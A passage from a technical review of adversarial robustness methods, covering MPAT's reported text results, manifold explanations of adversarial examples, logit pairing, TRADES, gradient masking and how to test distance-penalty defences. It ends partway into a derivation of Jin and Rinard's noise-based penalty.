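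Some of these figures are hard to believe. The largest gain in clean accuracy was for the Bi-LSTM on IMDB, from 93.4% to 96.9%, which would put this small network well ahead of BERT's 92.3%. On the sample of 1,000 reviews, the same network's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 88.2%, then supposedly rose to 93.7% under BERT-Attack. An attack on the defended network that starts from those same reviews should not raise accuracy, but in the results table it does so in five of the 30 combinations of defended classifier and attack. Zhang and colleagues also report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial texts that the classifier gets wrong. By their definitions, this rate and the accuracy on adversarial texts should add up to 100%, but for BERT with MPAT under BERT-Attack on IMDB they add up to 104.1%.

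The attacks on IMDB were probably weak as well. In Nguyen and Luu's tests, an undefended BERT kept only 6.5%, 2.3% and 1.0% accuracy under the same three attacks, although the attacks could change at most 10% of the words. Zhang and colleagues do not state their limits. With SAFER as the defence, accuracy under TextFooler was 84.9% in their test and 39.1% in Nguyen and Luu's. MPAT's 86.0% therefore cannot be compared with the 44.2% that Nguyen and Luu's own defence achieved. Zhang and colleagues repeated the PWWS attack on ten samples of texts per dataset and found a significant advantage for MPAT over both other defences. That advantage is unlikely to be due to sampling, but the repeated tests do not show how MPAT would perform against a stronger attack.

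### The missing ablation

MPAT combines paraphrases, synonyms, embedding perturbations and the activation penalty. Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to find out which of them matter. The table shows accuracy for some of the variants they tested, apparently under PWWS, since most of the figures for the full method match their PWWS results.

| Variant | LSTM, IMDB | BERT, IMDB | BERT, AG News | BERT, SNLI |
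|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.6% | 59.4% | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| Embedding perturbations only | 23.2% | 70.4% | 84.1% | 61.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 44.5% | 60.4% | 73.3% | 75.7% |
| Synonyms only | 80.3% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 77.6% |
| Synonyms and embedding perturbations | 82.3% | 78.6% | 83.6% | 82.9% |
| Full MPAT | 83.9% | 83.9% | 89.2% | 87.7% |

No variant removes only the penalty while keeping the texts and δ the same. Zhang and colleagues also set λ to 1 without trying other values, although they tested 25 combinations of ε and the replacement rate. Their results therefore do not show whether the penalty improves robustness, reduces it or has no effect.

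The richer training texts could account for much of the gain. For the LSTM on IMDB, synonyms alone provide 58.7 of the 62.3 points that the full method adds. PWWS also takes its synonyms from WordNet, so training on random WordNet substitutions directly prepares the model for that attack. That leaves 3.6 points for paraphrases, δ and the penalty together. For BERT on IMDB the remainder is larger, at 11.8 points, but the table doesn't show how much each of the three contributes. Small differences are also unreliable. On AG News, the full method's main results for the Bi-LSTM and the convolutional network (88.3% and 89.3%) are listed in the ablation under the variant without paraphrases, so someone may have swapped the rows.

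The clean accuracy is no better as evidence for the penalty. Zhang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the two rival defences. Nguyen and Luu report it for SAFER, which has no activation penalty. BERT scored 92.26% on clean IMDB reviews with SAFER and 92.15% without a defence, so training on word substitutions can evidently preserve clean accuracy by itself.

### Later tests on text

Better evidence comes from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, whose training loss is only a squared distance. They worked on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. Their method, LEAF, trains the text encoder to give an altered caption the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean one. LEAF also uses this distance to choose the alteration. The attack tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the vector furthest. It then tries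 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the vector furthest. LEAF also forbids edits that create a new English word, since changing a single letter can make the caption name a different object.

Paired with an already robust image encoder, the new text encoder raised accuracy on AG News under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 78.0%. Since the loss contains no classification term, the gain must come from matching the vectors. The choice of x′ also mattered. In a comparison of training settings, random edits improved accuracy under attack by 9.9 points and the 50-candidate search improved it by 18.7. This suggests that MPAT's random rewrites may make the penalty less effective than it could be, though the result is for single characters and may not carry over to synonyms.

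Bouri and Saoud compute an upper bound on how strongly each entry of the input can affect each entry of the output, and add the sum of these bounds to the loss, so they don't need to choose an x′. For an LSTM, the outputs are its hidden activations after each word. A small bound limits how far the outputs can move under any permitted substitution, whereas MPAT's penalty covers only the text it has sampled. On IMDB they report 84.3% certified accuracy, the share of reviews proven to be classified correctly under every permitted substitution.

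Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) report a negative result in *DeBERTa-ConPara*. To train a detector of AI-generated text, they added paraphrases to the training data and a loss term that pulls the representations of paraphrases together and pushes those of human and AI text apart. This combination did not improve their best detector when they weighted the term at 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. As with MPAT, they tested the paraphrases and the loss term together, so either could explain the result.

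Cleaning the input text, by replacing lookalike letters and deleting invisible characters, improved their detector far more. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector trained on cleaned text caught 11.05% of AI texts with lookalike letters. Cleaning those texts first raised the figure to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered texts. Software can undo such edits exactly, but it has no comparable way to recover a word replaced by a synonym.

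## Do adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

Testing whether attacks push inputs off the data manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. Nobody knows this for ordinary photographs, so the cleanest experiments use artificial images.

### Distance from a known manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random, so six numbers determine the image once the letter and typeface are fixed. They attacked classifiers with PGD, then searched for the six numbers that gave the image closest to each adversarial example. The distance between those two images is the example's distance from the manifold.

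The closest image was almost always the original letter, so the distance from the manifold nearly equalled the length of the perturbation. The attack had therefore moved the image almost at right angles to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found the same on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. Its manifold is unknown, so they approximated it around each image with a flat space through 50 nearest neighbours.

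They also explained why the gradient is likely to be at right angles to the manifold. Suppose training has made the loss equally low everywhere on the manifold near x. A small step along the manifold then leaves the loss unchanged, so ∇ₓL · v = 0 for every direction v along the manifold. The gradient is therefore at right angles to the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient moves off the manifold.

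However, random noise would leave the manifold at nearly the same angle. In n dimensions, a random vector has on average k/n of its squared length along a given k-dimensional surface. FONTS has a six-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional space, so the noise's component along the manifold is about √(6/784) = 9% of its length, and the noisy point lies about 99.6% of that length away from the manifold. The experiment is good evidence that adversarial examples leave the manifold, but harmless perturbations of the same size leave it too.

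### Attacks that stay on the manifold

An attacker can also be confined to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues did this by perturbing the numbers z that generate an image instead of its pixels:

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y)

Here dec is the program that turns z into an image, f is the classifier and η limits the change. The result counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its true label is still y. For real images, they trained a generator for each class as dec. The attacks made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8, instead of adding what looks like noise.

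They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, because such images could have appeared in the test set. Training on them improved clean accuracy on FONTS, though the benefit was smaller on datasets whose generators imitated real images less well. By contrast, adversarial training on ordinary, off-manifold examples needed 1.5 to 2 times as many FONTS images as normal training to reach the same clean accuracy.

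A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that the manifold matters. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network on 66 million computer-generated drawings of curves to recognise whether a curve crosses itself. Their program can compute the correct answer for any drawing, so they could check whether an attack had changed the true label. Clean accuracy was 98.75%. The most effective of nine sizes of on-manifold attack lowered it only to 94.8%, whereas a barely visible change to the pixels lowered it to 12.86%. The on-manifold errors tended to involve curves that only just crossed themselves or narrowly avoided it, which people also find hard.

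When Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the training images, the pixel attack lost most of its effect. The noise makes the network give the same answer throughout a small region around each image, but it contains no information about the manifold.

Goodfellow and colleagues found noise almost useless for training digit classifiers, but the size of the noise relative to the attack explains much of the difference between the two results. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel typically moves an image by 0.08 along any single direction, including the harmful one. That is about half the length of the pixel attack on the curves (0.15). Goodfellow and colleagues' noise moved a digit by at most about 0.25 along a typical direction, while their attack had a length of 7.

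### The dimpled manifold model

If most directions lead off the manifold, we still need to explain why such short steps in those directions change the classifier's answer. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposed an explanation based on the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches from one class to another.

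We can picture the data as red and blue points on a flat sheet in the middle of a room. In one set of simulations, the decision boundary first moved close to the whole sheet (the "clinging" phase) and then formed shallow dimples, passing below the red points and above the blue ones. It did not become a set of vertical walls between the red and blue areas. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary with a short vertical step, even if the nearest point of the other colour is far away.

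In this model, a steep gradient perpendicular to the sheet makes training easier, because shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes. Adversarial training deepens the dimples. The boundary then has to bend more sharply between neighbouring points of different classes, and it may miss small clusters, which lowers clean accuracy. An activation penalty that flattens the network in every direction would probably lower clean accuracy too.

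To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. They split each adversarial perturbation into a part along this manifold and a part at right angles to it. They also ran PGD with every step confined to one of these two sets of directions.

| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
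|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold, out of all pixel values | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Length of perturbation divided by length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio expected for a random vector | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| On-manifold part's share of the change in logits | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed by on-manifold attack, relative to ordinary PGD | 364% | 623% | 570% |
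| Distance needed by off-manifold attack, relative to ordinary PGD | 103% | 101% | 102% |

The last three rows add little independent support because they mostly follow from the second. Close to an image, the classifier is almost linear. If the ratio in the second row is R, an attack confined to the manifold therefore has to go R times as far as an ordinary one, and the on-manifold part of an ordinary perturbation causes 1/R² of the change in logits. For CIFAR-10 this predicts 559% and 3%, close to the measured 623% and 4%. R is therefore the main evidence, and it exceeds the value for a random vector only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial perturbations lie more along the manifold than random vectors do.

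The approximation is also crude. Shamir and colleagues report that the autoencoder's copy of a CIFAR-10 image was on average 7.88 away from the original, while an adversarial example was about 0.3 away. They measured the manifold's directions at the copy, and these may differ from the directions at the original image.

Large off-manifold gradients can also arise without any benefit to training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a network with one hidden layer and data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each update changes a hidden unit's weights by a multiple of some training input. If all inputs lie in the subspace, no update ever changes the part of the weights outside it, which keeps its random initial value. They proved that, with high probability, the gradient outside the subspace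 has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

where d is the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number outside the subspace, m the number of hidden units and k the number active for the given input. If half the units are active and 90% of the dimensions lie outside, this is 0.47, however large the network. They also proved that, when enough dimensions lie outside the subspace, a short step outside it can flip the answer. Smaller initial weights or weight decay reduce the problem. Real images fit the assumption only roughly, since a flat subspace needs 216 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10.

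Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each class. They generated images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, these images occupied about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of one class by the same measure. If each class's region spans almost all the input dimensions, every image is close to every other class.

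Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust network. Part of this correlation probably comes from the sampling method. For a fragile network, sampling takes only a tiny step from the starting noise, so the samples remain noise, which varies in nearly every dimension.

### Where adversarial examples land in the hidden layers

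All these measurements concern pixels, but the penalty compares hidden activations. Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, followed adversarial examples through two classifiers for digits and one for CIFAR-10. At each layer, they searched the training images from the correct class and the class the network had wrongly chosen. They found the images whose activations were nearest to the adversarial example's and calculated the share that belonged to the correct class.

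The result depended on the attack. PGD examples were near their own class in the early layers, but in the late layers of the CIFAR-10 network and one of the digit networks, almost all their neighbours came from the wrong class. Attacks that minimise the Euclidean length of the perturbation, or the sum of its absolute values, often produced examples whose neighbours came mostly from the correct class, even near the last hidden layer. For those examples, the error may arise only when the network turns the activations into logits. A second method, which measured distances to the region enclosed by each class's nearest activations, gave similar results.

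However, the perturbations also differed in size. On CIFAR-10, their average Euclidean length was 1.46 for PGD and 0.21 for the attack that minimises this length. The smaller perturbations are designed to only just cross the decision boundary, so they may not have moved the activations far. The contrast could therefore reflect the size of the perturbations rather than the norm each attack used.

In most layers, adversarial activations were also mixed in with those of ordinary test images, while noise images that the networks classified with at least 95% confidence formed separate groups. A PGD example thus tends to end up among the activations of another class, which "off the manifold" describes poorly. Moving its activation to the nearest clean one could leave it misclassified, whereas the activation penalty pulls it towards the activation of the same image without the perturbation.

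*GeoDetect* (2026), by contrast, reports that in CLIP, a model for images and captions, adversarial images had unusually large components in directions that clean images rarely use. The two findings are compatible because an activation can have mostly wrong-class neighbours and still be unusual in a few directions, which a count of neighbours from two classes would miss.

The type of model may also matter. In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations and divided it by the layer's size to get a relative dimension. They also measured the off-manifold part of each adversarial activation, meaning how much of it lay outside the main directions of variation in clean data. In BERT and the similar RoBERTa, relative dimension fell with depth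 and the off-manifold part grew. Image classifiers and text-generating models such as LLaMA-2 showed the reverse, with the largest off-manifold part in the early layers.

Altinisik and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers but usually maintains or slightly raises that of BERT-like models. They argue that perturbing an image classifier's input mostly creates off-manifold examples, which improve robustness, while perturbing BERT's input creates more on-manifold examples, which improve generalisation. If they are right, this is another reason not to attribute MPAT's clean accuracy to its penalty. But image and text models differ in many other ways, and a lower relative dimension makes even random perturbations fall further off the manifold.

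Their training method, SMAAT, perturbs the layer with the lowest relative dimension. In BERT this is the last layer, so the attack needs only a short backward pass. They report robustness gains of 8.6% on AG News, 15.7% on IMDB and 28.8% on Yelp reviews, with 25–33% of the computing time of standard adversarial training. The shorter pass saves time whether or not the manifold explanation is correct.

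### Fortified Networks: learning where clean activations lie

A defence that took the off-manifold account literally would learn where clean activations lie and move others back there. Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, built one from denoising autoencoders, which are small networks trained to remove noise from their input. They placed these between the layers of a classifier. Each one receives a layer's activations h, adds random noise n, and passes a cleaned version to the next layer:

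h → D(E(h + n))

The encoder E compresses the activations and the decoder D reconstructs them. When the noise is small, a well-trained denoising autoencoder moves its input in the direction in which clean data become more common. It learns from the whole distribution of clean activations, so it has information that a pairwise penalty lacks. The autoencoder also stays in the network after training, whereas a penalty affects only the weights.

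The training loss adds two terms to the classification losses on clean and adversarial images:

λᵣₑ꜀ · ‖D(E(h + n)) − h‖² + λₐdᵥ · ‖D(E(h′ + n)) − h‖²

The first term trains the autoencoder to reconstruct clean activations. The second term inputs the activations h′ of an adversarial image but keeps the clean h as the target, so it is an activation penalty applied after the autoencoder denoises h′.

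In an ablation on MNIST, nearly all of the gain over adversarial training alone came from the second term, which pairs each adversarial image with its clean original. Under FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.3, adversarial training alone reached 96.36% accuracy. Adding the autoencoders with only the first term, which learns the manifold of clean activations, raised this to 96.46%. Adding the second term raised it to 97.97%.

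The gains are small. Lamb and colleagues found that replacing the rectifier with a variant that lets small negative values through raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training to 99.2%, more than the autoencoders had achieved. On CIFAR-10, fortification raised accuracy under FGSM from 79.34% to 81.80% at a perturbation size of 0.03, and from 79.57% to 80.47% at 0.3. A robust network should do much worse when the perturbation is ten times larger, but accuracy hardly changed. These networks had trained on the same attack used to test them, so they had probably overfitted to it.

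### Smoothness without a manifold

The activation penalty can work even if the off-manifold account is wrong. Consider one unit in the first hidden layer, with weights w, that is active for both x and x′ = x + δ. Its two activations differ by w · δ, so it contributes ½(w · δ)² to the penalty. The gradient of this with respect to w is

(w · δ) δ

A training step against this gradient shrinks the component of w along δ and leaves the rest of w unchanged. This holds whether δ points along the manifold or away from it.

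In the setting that Melamed and colleagues studied, training on clean images never changes the part of the weights outside the data's subspace. This part stays random and makes the network fragile in those directions. Training on perturbed images with the penalty shrinks it, because δ also has a part outside the subspace. Plain adversarial training changes these weights too, so this effect isn't a reason to prefer the penalty.

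For deeper layers and small perturbations, the difference h(x + δ) − h(x) is approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the input. The penalty is then about ½‖Jδ‖², a smoothness constraint that limits how fast the activations change around each training image in the direction of the attack. The noise experiment by Kindermans and Staats suggests that such smoothness can provide much of the protection without any model of the manifold. But the penalty also makes the activations less sensitive along directions in which real images differ, because the formula does not distinguish these from other directions.

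## Logit pairing and TRADES: the penalty moved to the output

A penalty can compare a classifier's outputs instead of its hidden activations, so that it doesn't penalise differences between activations that leave the outputs unchanged. Two defences of this kind are adversarial logit pairing, which appeared in 2018, and TRADES, which appeared in 2019. Other researchers soon tested both much harder than anyone had tested MRnet, and only TRADES kept most of its reported robustness.

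### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from a gap in adversarial training. It teaches a network that a photograph of a cat and its perturbed copy both show cats, but not that the copy is more similar to that photograph than to any other picture of a cat. They added a term for this:

loss = L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x′, y) + λ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

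Here f(x) is the vector of logits, and x′ comes from a PGD attack on the classification loss. Na and colleagues had used nearly the same loss, but with the activations just before the final layer instead of the logits. Kannan and colleagues also gave the familiar manifold argument that pairing should make the logits depend on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, and not on off-manifold directions.

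Adversarial Logit Pairing's main result was on ImageNet. The attacks were targeted, which means they try to make the network choose one particular wrong class, and used changes of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps. Under these attacks, the best earlier defence kept 1.5% accuracy, and the paper's own adversarial training without pairing kept 3.9%. Pairing raised accuracy to 27.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 72%, from about 78% for the same architecture without a defence. The gains on easier datasets were much smaller, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN.

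Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) soon overturned the ImageNet result in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, using stronger attacks on a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the released test code significantly lowered the model's accuracy. A targeted attack with up to 1,000 steps and the same limit of 16/255 reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the attack's chosen class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

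Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. The released model's classification loss also used only clean images, whereas the paper mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested that combination in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained networks with and without pairing on three datasets, then attacked them with PGD, using many step sizes and random starting points. They also tested logit squeezing, a variant from the original paper that penalises the size of the logits and takes less compute because it needs no adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy under a default PGD attack with one starting point, then under their strongest attack. The perturbation limit was 76.5/255 on MNIST and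 16/255 on the other two datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Images used for the classification loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with logit squeezing | 70.6 → 5.0% | 27.0 → 1.7% | 12.8 → 0.8% |
| Clean, with pairing | 96.0 → 88.9% | 23.6 → 10.7% | 17.2 → 0.8% |
| Half adversarial | 95.6 → 88.2% | 18.6 → 7.3% | 25.1 → 9.4% |
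| Half adversarial, with pairing | 97.2 → 89.9% | 21.8 → 10.5% | 26.3 → 13.5% |
| All adversarial | 95.2 → 88.0% | 16.0 → 6.7% | 25.5 → 16.3% |
| All adversarial, with pairing | 96.6 → 85.7% | 19.0 → 6.4% | 25.4 → 16.5% |

Logit squeezing gave almost no real protection. The method in the second row is the most similar to MRnet, which also learned labels only from clean images. It worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet, which suggests that MRnet's design might not work on harder datasets either.

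When half of the training images were adversarial, pairing raised robust accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points under the strongest attack, while clean accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.4 points. When all the training images were adversarial, pairing lowered robust accuracy on two datasets and raised it by 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet. That gain amounts to two of the 1,000 test images, and clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues were not sure that even the larger gains were real, because a stronger attack might remove them.

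### Gradient masking

The failure of logit squeezing is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead an attacker to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and the method of Na and colleagues, which kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.015, or about 4/255.

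One cause of masking is the scale of the logits. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. If the correct logit is 5 higher than the other, this probability is 0.0067. Multiplying both logits by 30 doesn't change any prediction, but it reduces the probability to about 10⁻⁶⁵. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% accuracy under their version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, close to its 81.30% on clean images. The four attacks in AutoAttack together lowered it to 40.22%. One of the four avoids the problem by maximising a ratio of differences between logits, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.

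Penalising the distance between logits discourages this kind of masking, since larger logits are usually further apart. But it can cause another kind, in which the loss becomes so uneven that PGD gets stuck. Suppose an attacker can brighten some pixels by any amount up to 16. Brightening them by 3 moves the logits 0.2 away from their clean values. At 5 the logits are only 0.1 away, and at 12 they are 4 away and the answer is wrong. An attack that starts at zero and takes small steps uphill stops at 3, where the penalty, the squared distance, is only 0.04. At 12 it would be 16.

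Training can produce such a surface unintentionally, because each update directly lowers the distance only at the points the attack has found. The plots by Engstrom and colleagues fit this account, showing that around some images the loss was low in a small region and bumpy nearby. PGD needed more steps than on an undefended network but eventually succeeded. Mosbach and colleagues restarted PGD 10,000 times on individual images and found that for some images, only a few starting points led to an adversarial example.

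Plain adversarial training also tests only the points that its attack finds and can suffer the same failure, as the collapse of one-step training showed. But its target is a fixed label, whereas a distance penalty can also fall because the clean logits move. Logit pairing has the further weakness that its attack works on the classification loss, so x′ may not be where the logits differ most. TRADES fixes this mismatch between the attack and the penalty.

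### How TRADES divides the error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019; a different group from the one behind MPAT) derives its penalty from the definition of robust error. With two classes, labelled −1 and +1, the network has a single output f(x), and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The prediction is correct when f(x) · y is positive, where y is the true label. The robust error is the share of inputs x for which at least one permitted x′, possibly x itself, is misclassified.

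There are two ways for this to happen. The network may already misclassify x, which is an ordinary error. Or it may classify x correctly while the decision boundary is so close that some permitted x′ lies on the wrong side. No input can belong to both groups, so

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The two parts can conflict. In an example from the paper, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches from each interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that matches every label has no ordinary error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs +1 has no boundary, and its ordinary and robust errors are both 50%.

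Boundary error is a count, so it has no useful gradient. TRADES replaces it with an upper bound:

boundary error = Pr[ f(x) · y > 0 and some x′ has f(x) · f(x′) ≤ 0 ]

≤ Pr[ some x′ has f(x) · f(x′) ≤ 0 ]

≤ E[ max over x′ of φ(λ · f(x) · f(x′)) ]

The first line uses the fact that x and x′ get different answers when their outputs have opposite signs. The second drops the condition that the answer for x is correct. In the third, φ is a decreasing function that is at least 1 whenever its input is zero or negative, such as log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ), so it is never smaller than the count it replaces. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ instead of λ. They bounded the ordinary error in a similar way and proved that, for some data distributions, the combined bound is tight to within any chosen margin.

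Dropping the condition in the second line removes the label from the penalty, so training can apply the penalty to unlabelled images. But the penalty also pulls the output for x′ towards the output for x when the output for x is wrong, as *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out. MRnet's penalty has the same flaw. MART, a later method, treats misclassified images separately for this reason.

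The proof covers only two classes. For more classes, TRADES uses an analogous loss:

loss = L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here p(x) is the vector of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of pₖ(x) · ln(pₖ(x) / pₖ(x′)). It is zero when the two vectors are equal. If the clean image gives (0.9, 0.1) and the perturbed one (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is

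0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

If the perturbed image gives (0.4, 0.6) instead, which changes the predicted class, the divergence rises to 0.551. Adding the same number to all the logits of one image leaves the probabilities and the divergence unchanged, whereas logit pairing would penalise this shift. But with many classes, *THAT* (2021) found that classes with almost no probability account for most of the penalty, so it compares feature vectors from inside the network instead.

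The attack in TRADES searches for the perturbed input where the penalty, the divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs, is largest. Neither logit pairing nor MPAT does this. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at x, so the gradient there is also zero and the attack can't start from x. Training therefore adds a little random noise to x, then takes ten PGD steps to increase the divergence. The outer step changes the weights to reduce the divergence at the point found.

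### TRADES under stronger attacks

On CIFAR-10, with λ = 6 and a perturbation limit of 0.031 (almost 8/255), TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.61% under PGD with 20 steps and 56.43% with 1,000 steps. This small difference was encouraging because logit pairing had failed when the number of steps increased. A smaller λ raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy.

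AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the TRADES model by 3.35 points, to 53.08%. The model from Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and fell to 44.04% robust accuracy in the same test. TRADES therefore has nine points more robust accuracy than that model, but about two points less clean accuracy.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the penalty. Rice and colleagues later reached 53.42% robust and 85.34% clean accuracy with plain adversarial training, mainly by stopping before the network overfitted. Their network was wider, so this comparison isn't exact either, but much of the nine-point lead may come from training details unrelated to the KL term.

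The original TRADES model ranks 64th of the 76 CIFAR-10 models in the downloadable collection from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the last of which is undefended. The low rank is weak evidence against the penalty, since many higher-ranked models use more data or larger networks. For example, Carmon and colleagues kept the TRADES approach but added unlabelled images, and their model ranks 35th, with 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy.

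TRADES can still cause gradient masking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. One run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, which is a normal gap. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. With λ = 3 and batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs showed signs of masking. None did with λ = 6, and masking was rare on CIFAR-10 at this batch size.

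In an affected run, the network sometimes classified the perturbed training images better than the clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works. The gradient of the KL term also jumped, while that of the classification loss stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to the attack used in training. That attack and the penalty both compare one output with another, so neither uses the correct label as a fixed reference. Their remedy needed little extra computation. After each epoch, they measured how far PGD was from converging, and when the value was too high, they added noise to the images in the next ten batches. This raised the average AutoAttack accuracy of the affected runs from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in the normal runs.

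### How to test a distance penalty

These failures suggest that any penalty of this kind, including one on hidden activations, should be tested with a stronger attack than the one used in training. The attack should use more steps, several step sizes and many random starting points, and should be strengthened until accuracy stops falling. On MNIST, testing with the default attack overestimated the accuracy of logit squeezing by 65 points.

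An evaluation should include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. In the worse CIFAR-100 run from Li and colleagues, Square Attack, which uses random search, left 12.2% accuracy, while PGD left 28.7%. An attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so this result suggests gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs. The other four are one-step attacks beating iterative ones, random sampling finding adversarial examples that PGD misses, a larger perturbation limit not helping the attacker, and accuracy staying above zero with no limit. TRADES passed the last two checks in *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020), where its CIFAR-10 accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 42.51% at a limit of 10 to 11.17% at 20 and zero at 100. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test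 Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass such checks and still mask its gradients.

Gradient-free attacks can fail too. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the slope from the loss at random nearby points. With a single start, it left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, while the strongest PGD attack left 5.0%. Croce and Hein found a similar gap for a defence by Mustafa and colleagues that separates the hidden activations of different classes. The gradient-free Square Attack left 33.91% accuracy, slightly more than the 32.32% originally reported, but AutoAttack's four attacks together left 0.28%. A test should therefore combine the results of several attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does.

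None of AutoAttack's four attacks aims at a hidden layer, but RobustBench also invites attacks designed for a particular defence. For an activation penalty, two natural choices are

maximise ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖² and minimise ‖h(x′) − h(z)‖²

where h gives the activations of the penalised layer and z is an image from another class. The first searches for places within the limit where the penalty is still large. The second tries to give x′ the activations of an image with a different label. Neither gradient passes through the layers after h, so very large logits cannot hide it. A large distance is not itself an error, so these attacks succeed only when the predicted class changes. If training already used the first objective, as TRADES does for its outputs, repeating it from the same starting points would probably miss the same places.

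Li and colleagues' results show that the model must also be trained with several random seeds, because masking can occur in one run and not in the next. Each test also needs a baseline trained on the same adversarial examples without the penalty. In the original ImageNet experiment, pairing looked seven times as robust as adversarial training alone. When Mosbach and colleagues repeated the comparison on Tiny ImageNet with their strongest attack and fully adversarial training, the two methods differed by only 0.2 points.

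## Jin and Rinard, 2020: a penalty computed from random noise

Logit pairing and TRADES run an attack at every training step to find x′, and a network can overfit to that attack. Jin and Rinard's penalty needs no attack. It compares the network's responses to two randomly perturbed copies of each image, so training never needs a gradient with respect to the pixels. They derived the penalty from manifold regularisation in its original sense, the smoothness integral of Belkin and colleagues.

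### From an integral to pairs of images

The integral averages the squared slope of a function f along the manifold M:

∫‖∇ᴍf(x)‖² dP(x)
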